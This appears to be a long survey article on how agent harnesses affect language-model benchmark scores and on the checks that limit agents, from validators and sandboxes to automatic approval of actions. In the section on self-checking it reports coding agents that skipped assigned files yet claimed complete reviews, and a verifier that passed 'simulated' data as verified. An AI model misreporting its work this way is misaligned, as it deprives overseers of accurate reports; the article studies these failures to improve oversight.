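Unlike Liu and Han, the Shanghai team found an overall leader. They scored each harness as a percentage of the best result that any harness achieved with the same model on the same benchmark, counting only runs that ended properly. OpenCode averaged 87.5%, Pi 77.1%, Codex 73.6% and DeepAgents 64.2%, and OpenCode stayed first when they left out any one model or benchmark. But Codex was the best harness for Qwen3.6. DeepAgents runs often failed to end normally, so including DeepAgents widened the differences.

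The cause of a gap can be hard to find even with complete records. Kimi K2.7 scored about 12 on the multi-day workflows in both Codex and Pi, although almost all of those runs ended normally. In 40.5% of its attempts in Pi, Kimi described an action in its reasoning but never requested it. Attempts with this fault scored less than 1.3 points below the others in the same harness, so something else must explain most of the gap.

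Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, in *Just a Wrapper?*, looked for large harness effects in HAL's public results for 18 models, considering both cost and accuracy. In the most extreme cases, a specialised harness matched the accuracy of HAL's generalist harness for about one hundredth of the price. They estimate that this saving equals roughly two years of ordinary price cuts.

They also found that harnesses explained more of the variation in performance than models did, the opposite of Dan and colleagues' result. They first predicted each score from the benchmark and the cost of the run, then added the identity of either the model or the harness. Adding the harness improved the prediction more.

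This estimate probably understates the model's role. Stronger models tend to cost more, so the cost of a run partly reflects the model used. Most of the specialised harnesses also ran on only one benchmark, and Gundlach and colleagues caution that their results depend on using HAL's generalist harness as the baseline. That harness makes the model write Python code for every action, which suits some models badly.

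The analysis of rankings depends less on these choices. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions for AI assistants, two models kept the same order after a change of harness only about 58% of the time. If the rankings were unrelated, the figure would be 50%.

### What separates large gaps from small ones

Context management matters most when a task is too long to fit in the model's context window. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which context-management techniques nearly doubled a small model's score when its window was limited to 20,000 tokens. Their own study used larger windows, and mini-SWE-agent's lack of context management made little difference. Qwen3.8-27B ran out of context in that harness on 11 of the 45 hard tasks, but it also failed most of those tasks in the other harnesses.

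A harness can score badly because of a poor adapter, the code that connects it to a benchmark by passing on the task and collecting the answer. In one comparison Liu and Han describe, the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. METR found that its scoring code was rejecting some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, and rescored them. In Dan and colleagues' test, 13 attempts failed because two of the harnesses used a different version of a program than the grader did. An employee using the harness for real work would not encounter most of these problems.

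The model may also have learned to work in a particular harness. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from one harness lost up to 29 points in another, while models without that training varied far less. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may benefit from adapting Claude and Claude Code to each other. Liu and Han's results suggest that any such advantage is small on software repair. Claude Opus 5.5 solved no more of the hard tasks in Claude Code than in other harnesses, and although it scored about two points higher in Claude Code on the large set, the difference wasn't significant.

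Single runs make gaps look larger, especially when researchers try many combinations and then discuss the largest difference. Scores also depend on how researchers count repeated attempts. In OpenCode, MiniMax solved 62.8% of the software repairs on average across four attempts, but 82.2% if a task counts as solved when any of the four succeeded. Comparing the best of several attempts in one harness with a typical attempt in another could therefore show a gap of nearly 20 points even if the harnesses performed equally well.

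The harness's effect also depends on the kind of work. Developers have spent years improving harnesses for software repair, and a shell is enough for much of it. The Shanghai team's largest gaps were in planning with a long history and in multi-day workflows, which harness developers have worked on less. But the kind of work can't be the whole explanation, because MiniMax still had a gap of more than 30 points on software repair.

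The measured gain also depends on how weak the baseline harness is. Opus 4.5 did no better in Claude Code than in METR's simple ReAct loop, but it scored more than 35 points higher on CORE-Bench in Claude Code than in the project's own CORE-Agent. The company with the expense agent would therefore get its best estimate of what a new harness would add by testing it against the current one. It could first check whether its agent is losing parts of long conversations or sending responses that stop halfway, since those faults may be easy to fix without switching harnesses.

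### The case for disclosing the harness

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, a position paper by Zhang and colleagues (not the Shanghai group), argues that agents' scores on long tasks are not valid for comparing models unless the harness is public. In its main example, SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a standard harness, but Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when it moved from that harness to Claude Code. A reader who saw only the two Opus scores would think the second came from a much better model.

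They go further and claim that on long tasks, for models of similar ability, the harness often explains at least as much of the variance as the model. They propose testing this with a crossed design, and the claim would fail if the model's share were larger. The claim is still open. Dan and colleagues' result seems to count against it, because the model's share was about nine times the harness's, but that depended mostly on Inkling, which was clearly weaker than the other two models. In Liu and Han's study, changing the model altered twice as many results as changing the harness, but those models weren't of similar ability either, solving from about 10 to 38 hard tasks. Some of the position paper's evidence comes from companies reporting on their own products.

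The case for disclosure doesn't depend on it. Interactions between model and harness are enough to make a ranking of models unreliable when each model runs in a different harness, and there is good evidence that they occur. Besides the reversals in the Shanghai study, Liu and Han cite a preregistered comparison on GAIA that found a significant interaction.

Zhang and colleagues accept two ways of comparing models. Researchers can run every model in the same published harness, or use a crossed design and report how much of the variance comes from each part. A single harness takes fewer runs, but the ranking may hold only for that harness. METR's preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so either choice would have put one model at a disadvantage. A crossed design avoids this, but the number of runs grows quickly. Seven models in three harnesses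 with one rerun each would take 42 runs of the whole benchmark.

Gundlach and colleagues would choose a leaderboard's harness according to its purpose. To predict how an agent will perform in use, the leaderboard should use the harness that people will actually run. To find the most a model can do, it should try several harnesses and take the best score. Taking the best score favours whichever model had the most attempts, so the leaderboard should also report the number of harnesses and runs.

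Liu and Han ask researchers to publish a rerun beside every claimed difference and to name the model they used. Researchers should also report the harness version. In another study Liu and Han cite, token use nearly doubled over 35 consecutive releases of one harness with a fixed model, with no significant gain in score. The settings matter as much as the version, because nobody could have predicted OpenCode's trouble with Qwen3.8-27B without knowing OpenCode's limit on response length.

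## Does a stronger model need less harness?

Part of a harness makes up for the model's weaknesses. It may restate the goal in a long conversation, split a job into stages, or stop a run that is stuck in a loop. A model that can do these things itself should gain less from that part of the harness, and might do just as well in a very simple one. We can call this the absorption hypothesis, because the model absorbs work that the harness used to do.

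The amplification hypothesis predicts the opposite, that the gain from a richer harness grows as models improve. A rich harness offers many tools, helper agents and written guides that the model can open when it needs them. A weak model may ignore these or be confused by them, while a strong one can use them to do better work.

Researchers can test both ideas by running models of increasing strength in a simple harness and a richer one. The gap between the two scores should narrow if absorption is right and widen if amplification is right. But the gap also narrows when tasks become too easy. A model that solves 95% of the tasks in the simple harness can't gain more than five points from a better one. So it helps to measure the share of failures the richer harness removes, as well as the points it adds. A rise from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of the failures, and so does a rise from 90% to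 92%.

### Repairing software and building it from scratch

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, found signs of absorption in one kind of programming work and of amplification in two others.

They began with public results for Claude models on SWE-bench Verified. The table shows how many points three richer harnesses gained over mini-SWE-agent with the same model. The percentages in brackets are the share of mini-SWE-agent's failures that each gain removes.

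| Harness | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 9.6 (20%) | 4.1 (12%) | – |
| OpenHands | 13.6 (29%) | 5.5 (16%) | – |
| "Tools" | 10.4 (22%) | 7.5 (21%) | 5.6 (17%) |

The gain in points shrank in every row. For the "Tools" entry, the share of failures removed hardly changed between the two Sonnet models, so the gain shrank mostly because there were fewer failures left to remove. For SWE-agent and OpenHands, the share fell by nearly half, which looks more like absorption.

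Hu and colleagues then ran five Qwen models and five DeepSeek models in mini-SWE-agent and in OpenCode, a much fuller harness. On 300 repair tasks from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead fell from 6.0 points with Qwen3-Max, the weakest of the Qwen models, to 2.7 points with Qwen3.7-Max, the strongest. In OpenCode, the stronger models took about as many steps as the weaker ones but made 72 tool calls per task instead of 40.

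The DeepSeek results were less regular. OpenCode hardly helped the early DeepSeek-R1, helped the middle models more, and made almost no difference to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 34.3% with it and 33.7% without. Hu and colleagues suggest that a weak model can't use a complex harness reliably and a strong one can manage without it, so the models in between gain most.

These trends are tentative because Hu and colleagues report no reruns or confidence intervals. OpenCode's lead with the Qwen models fell from 18 tasks to 8, and the rerun studies found that an unchanged setup's score can move by several points between runs.

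The other two benchmarks involve more open-ended work. In ProgramBench, the agent can run a finished program and has to write a new one that behaves the same way, often in tens of thousands of lines of code. In GitTaskBench, it has to work out how to reach a goal using an existing codebase. On ProgramBench, only the newest models, such as Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, consistently did better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. On GitTaskBench, OpenCode's advantage began with Qwen3.6-Max among the Qwen models and DeepSeek-V3.1 among the DeepSeek models.

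Repairing a fault usually means changing a few functions in a few files, in much the same order each time. Hu and colleagues think developers may also have trained recent models specifically for such repairs, so the models need less help from a harness. If so, a model's strength matters less than whether its training covered the work, and a harness may matter again whenever people take on a new kind of task.

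### Which parts help the strongest models?

To find out where the gains on ProgramBench came from, Hu and colleagues built NanoHarness, a version of mini-SWE-agent with parts they could switch on separately. They tested it with the two strongest models on all 200 tasks. The table shows the change in score compared with mini-SWE-agent, in points.

| Change | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
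| Tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files | +4.6 | +3.5 |
| Task-specific subagents | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| Context compression | −4.9 | −3.9 |
| All parts together (NanoHarness) | +7.4 | +6.2 |
| OpenCode instead | +8.8 | +7.3 |
| Claude Code instead | +9.5 | +7.6 |

A subagent is a helper that the main agent can call. It starts with an empty history, has a limited set of tools and sends back a report. The task-specific subagents studied how the original program behaves, compared it with the new program, and checked the work before submission. Hu and colleagues also tried general subagents for the usual stages of software development, such as analysing requirements and designing the architecture, and these lowered both models' scores. The researchers suggest that general subagents add coordination work and produce documents that don't match what the task needs.

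A to-do list helped both models a little. Written guides that the models could open when needed also helped, and they helped DeepSeek more.

Context compression, which shortens the history, cut the text sent to the models by 54% and 77%. ProgramBench depends on small details of how a program behaves, and Hu and colleagues think the shortened history dropped some of them. The agents also took far fewer steps, 62 instead of 104 for Qwen, so they may have stopped before the work was complete. Compression can help a lot when the context window is very small, so its value depends on the window's size.

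Two of the rebuilt programs show what the better harness changed. On the first, the Qwen model in mini-SWE-agent ran the original program 133 times to see how it behaved but passed only 25% of the tests, while in NanoHarness it ran the program 43 times and passed 68%. On the second, it ran the original only three times in mini-SWE-agent and passed 62%, while in NanoHarness it ran the program 45 times and passed 75%. Both models could do more of the work than they did in the simple harness, which supports amplification.

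NanoHarness also included the two parts that did harm when used alone. Hu and colleagues don't report a version with only the helpful parts, so a smaller harness might do better still. They also tested the parts only with strong models, so we can't tell from this experiment which ones a weak model needs.

### Three harnesses for general questions

Before collecting data for *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) registered a prediction of absorption, namely that the study's three leading models would be less sensitive to the choice of harness than the two cheaper ones.

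The study used 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2) from GAIA, with three attempts at each question. Each of the five models ran in three harnesses:

- *ReAct*, the simple loop.
- *Planner-Actor-Rater*, in which the model plays three roles. The planner proposes steps, the actor carries them out, and the rater accepts the answer or sends it back.
- *Planner-then-executor*, in which the model writes a plan without using any tools, and a fresh prompt then carries it out.

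The table shows the gap in points between the best and worst harness for each model. The last column compares only the two harnesses with planners. In each cell, the first number includes every run, and the second excludes runs that ended because of a software fault.

| Model | Level 1, all three | Level 2, all three | Level 2, planner harnesses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3 / 25.0 | 20.2 / 26.2 | 20.2 / 26.2 |
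| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.9 / 13.4 | 9.7 / 22.1 | 2.3 / 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.6 / 2.9 | 14.0 / 27.9 | 4.3 / 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 5.7 / 5.7 | 16.7 / 16.7 | 10.9 / 10.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.8 / 3.8 | 5.8 / 5.8 | 4.3 / 4.3 |

Without the faulty runs, the Level 1 gaps shrink as the three Claude models get stronger, from 25 points for the weakest to 3 for the strongest, as Starace had predicted. At Level 2 they don't shrink, and Opus, the strongest of the three, has the largest gap in the study, at 28 points. Starace therefore rejected the prediction and concluded that harnesses won't necessarily matter less as models improve. One explanation is that the Level 1 questions are too easy for Opus to show a difference. Another is that a poor harness leaves more ability unused when the model is strong and the question is hard.

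The 28-point gap depends on leaving out runs that ended when Anthropic's tool for opening web pages returned an unexpected error code. This happened in 314 runs, all with Claude models in the two planner harnesses. If these runs count as failures, Opus scores 69.8% in Planner-Actor-Rater and 55.8% in ReAct, a gap of 14 points. Leaving them out raises the Planner-Actor-Rater score to 83.7%. But the error occurred when the harness had removed earlier web addresses from a long history, so it probably affected longer runs more often. If those runs were also on harder questions, leaving them out overstates the Planner-Actor-Rater score, and the true gap is between 14 and 28 points.

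The harnesses also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser but no text editor, while the two planner harnesses had a web search tool and a text editor. Starace acknowledges that comparisons with ReAct therefore mix the effects of the loop and the tools.

The last column avoids this problem, and its results are quite different. Haiku, the weakest model, did more than 20 points better with Planner-Actor-Rater than with planner-then-executor, while for Sonnet, Opus and GPT-5.5 the two harnesses were too close to tell apart. Gemini did 11 points better with planner-then-executor. Apart from Gemini's, these results agree with absorption. They are only part of the answer, though, because both harnesses are elaborate and the column doesn't compare either with a simple one.

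Chance alone would also produce a gap between the best and worst of three scores. It could explain all of GPT-5.5's 5.8-point gap, since no two of its harnesses had a statistically significant difference in score.

Starace planned to let the models reason before acting, but switched reasoning off because its cost was unpredictable. Hu and colleagues also switched it off. Reasoning is one of the main ways a model could take over planning from a harness, so both studies may make harnesses look more necessary than they are in normal use.

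The planner harnesses did help the Claude models in other ways. At Level 2, the five models averaged 22 tool calls per attempt in ReAct, about nine in Planner-Actor-Rater and six in planner-then-executor. After a tool error, they reached the right answer in 38% of attempts in ReAct and 57% in Planner-Actor-Rater. But dividing the work among several roles clearly raised accuracy only for the Claude models. Gemini gained 6 points over ReAct and GPT-5.5 gained 2, and neither gain was distinguishable from zero.

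### Models small enough for one graphics card

Very small models show what a harness does when the model can barely work as an agent at all. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, ran four models with between 0.75 and 4.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. All four fit on an ordinary graphics card with 8 GB of memory. Each model did 18 office and programming tasks in five harnesses, and software scored the files it left behind from 0 to 1. These are the average scores:

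| Parameters | Mingbird | Pi | Goose | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 billion | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 1.9 billion | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 3.7 billion | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| 4.7 billion | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.15 |

Mingbird had the highest average at every size. Wang and Huang wrote it themselves for models of this size, so an independent test would be more convincing. They had registered four comparisons in advance, between Mingbird and Goose at each size, and only those at 0.75 and 4.7 billion parameters remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

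Wang and Huang conclude that their four model sizes can't settle whether a harness matters more or less as models grow. Mingbird's lead over the best rival harness shrank from about 0.46 with the smallest model to 0.07 with the largest, which looks as if the larger model absorbed some of the harness's work. But Mingbird and Goose both got full marks on eight of the 18 tasks with the largest model, which left little room for a difference between them. The gap between the best and worst harness was about as wide with the largest model as with the smallest, because Mini-SWE-agent rejected any reply that didn't contain a shell command in the right format, and the Qwen models often failed to produce one. The 3.7-billion model also comes from a different family from the others, so the models differ in more than size.

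Their most useful result suggests that Mingbird's completion checks explain little, if any, of the lead. They had built Mingbird around these checks, which test whether the work is complete before a run may end. Switching them off changed the average score by at most 0.12, and the change was not statistically distinguishable from zero at any size.

A much simpler rule, which blocks a tool call after the model has repeated it several times, mattered far more. Without it, the smallest model's score fell by 0.41, and the model produced none of the required files on eight tasks where it had produced at least one with the rule on. On one task in Pi, the smallest model tried to list a folder's contents 274 times. The command failed every time, and each error message made the prompt longer until the context window was full. In Mingbird, the same model also repeated a call, but the harness disabled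 that call and cleared most of the history, and the model then finished the task.

The size of that effect is uncertain. With Mingbird unchanged, the smallest model's average score was 0.66, 0.50 and 0.43 in three rounds, and Wang and Huang ran each task only once with the rule and once without it. The difference in whether files existed at all is harder to attribute to chance, because the results with and without the rule differed eight times, always in the same direction.

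A strong model is much less likely to repeat a failing command hundreds of times, so the part of a harness that prevents this should be among the first to become unnecessary. In Liu and Han's tests, Claude Opus 5 could do without much more of the harness than that. Wang and Huang cite a comparison of six harnesses with three lightweight coding models, in which the same model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 44 points between harnesses.

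### Harnesses that strong models write for weak ones

A strong model can also write the harness. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked one model, the builder, to write a harness for a weaker one. The weaker model answered questions from four benchmarks on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. A typical question asks where a character will look for an object that someone moved while the character was away.

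The builder got 195 sample questions with answers. It could write any prompts or code, test them on the sample and revise them. Qian and colleagues then ran the finished harness on the complete set of 3,900 questions. Without a harness, the weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini, scored 0.49 and the larger GPT-5.4 scored 0.62. The builder's harness raised GPT-5.4-mini's score in all 57 runs, to 0.76 on average and 0.91 in the best run. A harness that people had designed for such questions scored 0.94.

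Stronger builders generally wrote better harnesses. Those written by GPT-5.5 averaged 0.88, while those that GPT-5.4-mini wrote for itself averaged 0.68. The average for Claude Opus 4.7's harnesses rose from 0.71 to 0.86 as Qian and colleagues had it reason more.

When five builders wrote harnesses for both GPT-5.4-mini and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash, the weaker model gained more. GPT-5.4-mini's score rose by 0.26 on average, from 0.49 to 0.75, while Gemini's rose by 0.11, from 0.76 to 0.87. This seems to support absorption, but GPT-5.4-mini also had more room to improve. The harnesses removed nearly the same share of each model's errors, about 51% for GPT-5.4-mini and 46% for Gemini.

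The builders' harnesses sometimes lowered the stronger model's scores, which the averages don't show. Gemini fell from 0.82 to 0.77 on one benchmark and from 0.98 to 0.96 on another, while GPT-5.4-mini gained 0.16 and 0.24 on the same two. Instructions that help a weak model can therefore hinder a stronger one that already has a good method.

Much of the gain came from ordinary code that took over part of the reasoning. On the simplest benchmark, the answer often depends only on whether a character saw a change happen, which a program can work out by following rules. The harnesses written by GPT-5.5 scored 1.00 there. In such cases the harness solves the problem, and the weak model does little more than read the question.

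The gains may not carry over to agents in general. The questions had only a few possible answers and required no long chains of tool calls, and a program can't replace the model as easily when every request is different. The approach seems better suited to narrow work, such as taxi claims, where a strong model could write the rules once and a cheap model could handle the claims.

### Can training move the harness into the model?

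If a model can learn to do what its harness does, developers should be able to speed this up by training the model on records of what the harness did. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) studies when this works and proves that in one setting it can't.

Their proof uses the problem of finding out whether a network contains a route from one point to another. In the expense agent's company, the points could be people, with a link from Ana to Ben if Ana may forward claims to Ben. The question is whether a claim can get from a new employee to the finance director. A harness can answer it using a model that only looks up single links:

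1. The harness puts the employee on a list of people the claim can reach.
2. It takes a person from the list and, for everyone else in the company, asks the model whether there is a link from that person to them.
3. It adds anyone new to the list.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it reaches the finance director or has checked everyone on the list.

With $N$ people, this takes at most $N^2$ trivial questions, and the harness only has to store which people it has reached and checked.

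Now suppose the model has to answer the whole question at once from the full list of links. Language models have a fixed number of layers, and earlier theoretical work showed that, under standard assumptions about numerical precision, such models can compute only what a class of shallow circuits called $\mathsf{TC}^0$ can compute. Finding routes is among the hardest problems in the class $\mathsf{NL}$, and most complexity theorists believe that $\mathsf{NL}$ contains problems outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$. If they are right, no model of fixed depth and reasonable size can answer correctly for every possible network, however it is trained.

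A little reasoning doesn't help either. Suppose the model may first write a text whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input length $n$, say $c\log_2(n+1)$ symbols from an alphabet $\Sigma$. The number of texts it could write is

$$|\Sigma|^{\,c\log_2(n+1)} = (n+1)^{\,c\log_2|\Sigma|}$$

The number of possible texts grows only as a power of $n$, so a shallow circuit of reasonable size can check them all in parallel. The model with its short reasoning therefore still can't do more than $\mathsf{TC}^0$ allows.

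The theorem leaves plenty of room for absorption. It covers only short reasoning, but many current models can write thousands of tokens before they answer, and longer reasoning can increase what a model can compute. It also concerns solving every network, including very large ones, so a model might still handle every network that a real company would give it. And the conjecture behind the theorem is widely believed but unproven.

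Gai and colleagues' experiments show that the gap can close in practice. They trained very small models on puzzles, put each in a harness that searches for a solution, and then trained a second model of the same size on the records. The second model stayed below the first model in its harness, even with more data and longer training. But it caught up under any of three conditions:

- *A larger model.* With enough parameters, the second model matched the harness and eventually did better.
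- *A simpler harness.* When the harness only deleted the last few tokens after an error and tried again, a model of the same size could learn to do this itself, at least on the kind of puzzle it had trained on.
- *Longer reasoning.* On arithmetic problems with 20 steps, a model that had learned to write out only the first few steps did far worse than one with a harness. A model that wrote out 19 or 20 steps did just as well.

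The same pattern appeared with a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on competition mathematics. It solved about 31% of the test problems in one attempt and 43.6% in the largest harness, which called the model 85 times and merged the attempts in groups. Training the model on the harness's records raised its score only to about 36%. A model with 4 billion parameters closed the gap.

Gai and colleagues also put a similar harness around QED-Nano, a small model trained intensively to write mathematical proofs. The harness gave no clear gain with up to seven calls to the model. Only a much larger harness did, and it produced more text than the researchers could have used for training. This fits absorption, because training had already given the model much of what a small harness could offer.

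A model that absorbs a harness's way of working may do badly when the tools or format differ. This happened in a study, cited by Liu and Han, of models trained on one harness's records.

### When the expense agent gets a stronger model

If the company replaces the model in its expense agent, the best candidates for removal from the harness are the parts that correct the old model's recurring mistakes, such as rules against repeated calls, reminders of the goal and detailed instructions on how to reason. Gemini's lower scores with the builders' harnesses suggest that keeping these parts could hurt performance as well as waste tokens.

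However strong the new model is, it still needs the policy lookup and the filing tool. It can't know that the company pays up to €50 for a taxi unless it can see the policy, and it can't file a claim without access to the accounts. A stronger model may even justify more tools of this kind, because it can do more with them.

To find out which other parts the new model still needs, the company could switch them off one at a time and run the same past claims through each version more than once. It should include hard claims, such as a hotel bill with a missing page, as well as taxi receipts. If the new model already gets nearly every taxi receipt right, testing only on those would make every part of the harness look unnecessary.

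## What do built-in checks add?

A stronger model should misread fewer receipts, but the company still has to deal with the ones it misreads. The narrow expense-claims agent has two built-in checks that help. The rule about matching totals improves its work, because a rejected claim prompts the agent to read the receipt again. The €200 rule mainly limits the agent by holding larger claims for a manager, so one mistake can't cost the company much. The agent can also stop on its own to ask the employee a question, but only if the model recognises that it needs to.

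### Checks that improve the work

A *validator* is ordinary code that compares the agent's output with a rule. The matching rule catches a €42 fare the agent enters as €24, but misses a private dinner the agent files as a client lunch, because the totals agree. A validator uses no tokens when a claim passes, and a rejection adds one or two rounds of the loop. Software tests work the same way and catch only the faults someone wrote a test for. Having the model write the tests is risky because they may reject correct work, as many of Agentless's did.

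A *retry* repeats a call that failed. If the accounting system times out, a second attempt may well work and takes only a few seconds. Retrying doesn't correct a wrong total, and if a payment went through but its confirmation was lost, a retry can pay the claim twice. An idempotency key, a unique number that the harness sends with each request, lets the accounting system ignore repeats. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark called LIMBO in which adding such a key cut the rate of duplicated actions from 28% to 4%. They also warn that a model writes a new request each time, so a key based on the original request might not match the repeat. The expense harness could base the key on the receipt instead.

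A *reviewer step* is another call to a model, which reads the finished work and either accepts it or returns it with comments. It can judge meaning, so it might question a client lunch that includes two children's meals. It has to read the receipt, the policy and the claim, which adds about one round to a four-round taxi claim, even if the claim has no mistake. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argue for automated code review because agents produce more code than people can check thoroughly.

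Controlled tests of reviewer steps have had mixed results. Starace's harness with a rater clearly raised accuracy only for the Claude models, and Wang and Huang's completion checks made no detectable difference to very small models. Hu and colleagues' task-specific subagents helped, but reviewing was only part of what the subagents did.

### Self-checking with and without new information

The simplest reviewer is the agent itself, when the harness prompts it to check its answer before finishing. Wang and colleagues cite *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that such self-checking can fail to improve a model's reasoning or make it worse. Methods that give the model feedback, or have it answer independent questions about its draft, do better. Similarly, in Tian and colleagues' test with faulty tools, a diagnosis helped the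 models far more than extra rounds did.

Models often don't notice an error without help. In a study by Kraishan (2026) that Wang and colleagues cite, agents flagged an explicit tool error in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. The expense agent would probably notice a message that the receipt reader had crashed, but it would be less likely to question a result of €24 for a €42 fare.

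An agent's account of its own checking isn't reliable either. In another study, coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. The harness can record which files the agent opened, and that record is better evidence than the agent's report.

Catching mistakes early also helps because one error may lead to more, as the fall in SWE-agent's success rate after a failed edit suggests.

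### Which checks reach which errors?

Wang and colleagues had Claude read the full records of 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, most of them on research questions. For each run, Claude identified the earliest error that led to the failure and the checks that were in a position to catch it.

The errors typically began 18% of the way through the run. In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. In one run, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

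An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and agents responded to trouble in 34, usually by replanning or retrying. None of these responses fully removed the error, because agents tended to change their next action but keep the false belief behind it. For example, an expense agent that has mistaken dollars for euros might respond to a rejected claim by changing the date but not the currency.

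The table shows how many of the 95 runs each check could have reached, and in how many it was the most direct remedy.

| Check | Could have reached the error | Most direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent model that reviews the evidence | 74% | 11 runs |
| Goal, limits and conditions for success, fixed at the start | 67% | 17 runs |
| Checking a belief against the outside world before acting | 43% | 17 runs |
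| Rule that stops a stalled run | 40% | 14 runs |
| Recording where each stored fact came from | 38% | 20 runs |
| Review by a person | 33% | 0 runs |
| Permission rule on each action | 32% | 3 runs |
| Tests | 21% | 8 runs |

Recording sources is the most direct remedy for invented facts. If the expense harness stored a total only with the receipt it came from, the model couldn't add an invented one. Tests probably rank low because most of these tasks were questions with no test to run. They would presumably catch far more errors in software repair.

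Restoring the agent's own state to the moment before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or a stopping rule, so the agent would have made the same error again. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that could help with some of these. It saves matching copies of the agent's context and environment, and gives the agent information from the failed attempt when it returns to an earlier copy.

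Wang and colleagues do not report that people verified Claude's records, and they judged, without rerunning the agents, what each check could have done. To partly validate the records, they compared the earliest error that Claude identified with the step that people had marked as decisive, which can come later. The two were at most one step apart in 59% of the 88 runs with such a label. The sample also provides little evidence about checks that prevent damage, because in 92 of its runs no action touched a shared or outside system.

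### Checks that limit the agent

A *permission rule* allows or blocks a tool call before it runs. It adds almost no overhead and doesn't depend on the model following instructions. According to *Running Codex safely*, OpenAI's own network rules for Codex allow expected destinations, block unwanted ones and require approval for unfamiliar domains. The expense company could allow its agent to use the accounting system, block payroll and require approval for any website the agent hasn't used before.

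Permission rules work on what software can recognise, such as a command, a file path or a web address. An instruction such as "never claim for alcohol" depends on what a receipt contains, so a permission rule can't express it. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security instructions that programmers write for Claude Code with the product's built-in controls. A classifier found a matching control for 16.6% of the instructions, but human labellers agreed with only about 35% of its matches in a sample, so the true share is probably closer to 6%. For most such instructions, the only protection is that the model usually follows them.

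An *isolated environment*, or sandbox, blocks every action that reaches outside it, including harmful ones that nobody thought to forbid. It takes work to set up, and each new ability needs another exception to the isolation. A fully isolated expense agent, for example, couldn't file a claim.

A *budget* caps the tokens, time or calls that an agent may use. It stops an agent that is stuck in a loop, but it can also end a good run, as the response limit did in Xu and colleagues' tests. Content filters can have the same side effect. In 26 of 58 runs of one system that Wang and colleagues examined, the model provider's filter stopped the main agent, and in 25 of those the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

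Benchmarks seldom show how much limits reduce an agent's performance. Vaughan (2026) points out in *Permission Denied* that coding benchmarks run agents with full administrator rights and open network access, which few companies would allow.

*Human approval* can catch errors that no rule describes, if the approver has the evidence and pays attention. But approval can take far longer than the work itself. The expense agent may prepare a €300 claim in a minute and then wait for the manager to get out of a meeting. Even so, people remain the usual check. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

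### When the agent stops to ask

An agent stops to ask when the model generates a question instead of a tool call, which pauses the loop until someone replies. Asking uses few tokens, but the user has to answer, and a question sent at six in the evening may hold up the work until morning. It suits cases where the agent needs information that only a person has, such as which project should pay for a taxi.

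Anthropic's usage data showed that Claude Code asks more questions on complex tasks, so models can do this to some extent. But an agent can't ask about a mistake it hasn't noticed. In CUA-Recovery, a benchmark cited by Wang and colleagues, agents start from one of 2,250 computer screens on which something has already gone wrong. In the best result, they recognised the error only 44% of the time. The harness can't force a model to be unsure, so the company still needs the €200 rule for claims the agent is wrongly confident about.

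### How a check can raise autonomy

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, a user who has to approve every file edit and shell command can't start a large task and walk away. A reliable automatic check can remove the need for those approvals even if the model stays the same.

Suppose the expense agent gets 950 of every 1,000 claims right, and the company will accept at most ten wrong payments. Without an automatic check, people have to look at every claim. The company adds a check that flags 90% of the wrong claims and, by mistake, 2% of the right ones. People look at the 64 flagged claims, correct the 45 that are wrong, and find that the other 19 were right. Five wrong payments go through. People no longer have to look at the other 936 claims, even though the model is no more accurate than before.

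If the check flagged only half of the wrong claims, 25 wrong payments would go through and the company would have to keep reviewing everything. The company should therefore measure how often the check accepts the agent's mistakes. Overall accuracy can be high even when the check misses many of them, because a check that accepted every claim would be right 95% of the time.

Agents with similar accuracy can need very different amounts of human review. Wang and colleagues cite a study called READY, in which two systems differed by only 0.3 points in accuracy when they worked alone. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's.

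### Automatic approval in Codex and Claude Code

OpenAI and Anthropic have both replaced many approval prompts with decisions by a model. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version. Codex runs freely inside its sandbox. When it asks to do something outside it, a separate agent considers the user's intent, the security policy and the likely damage, and approves or denies the request.
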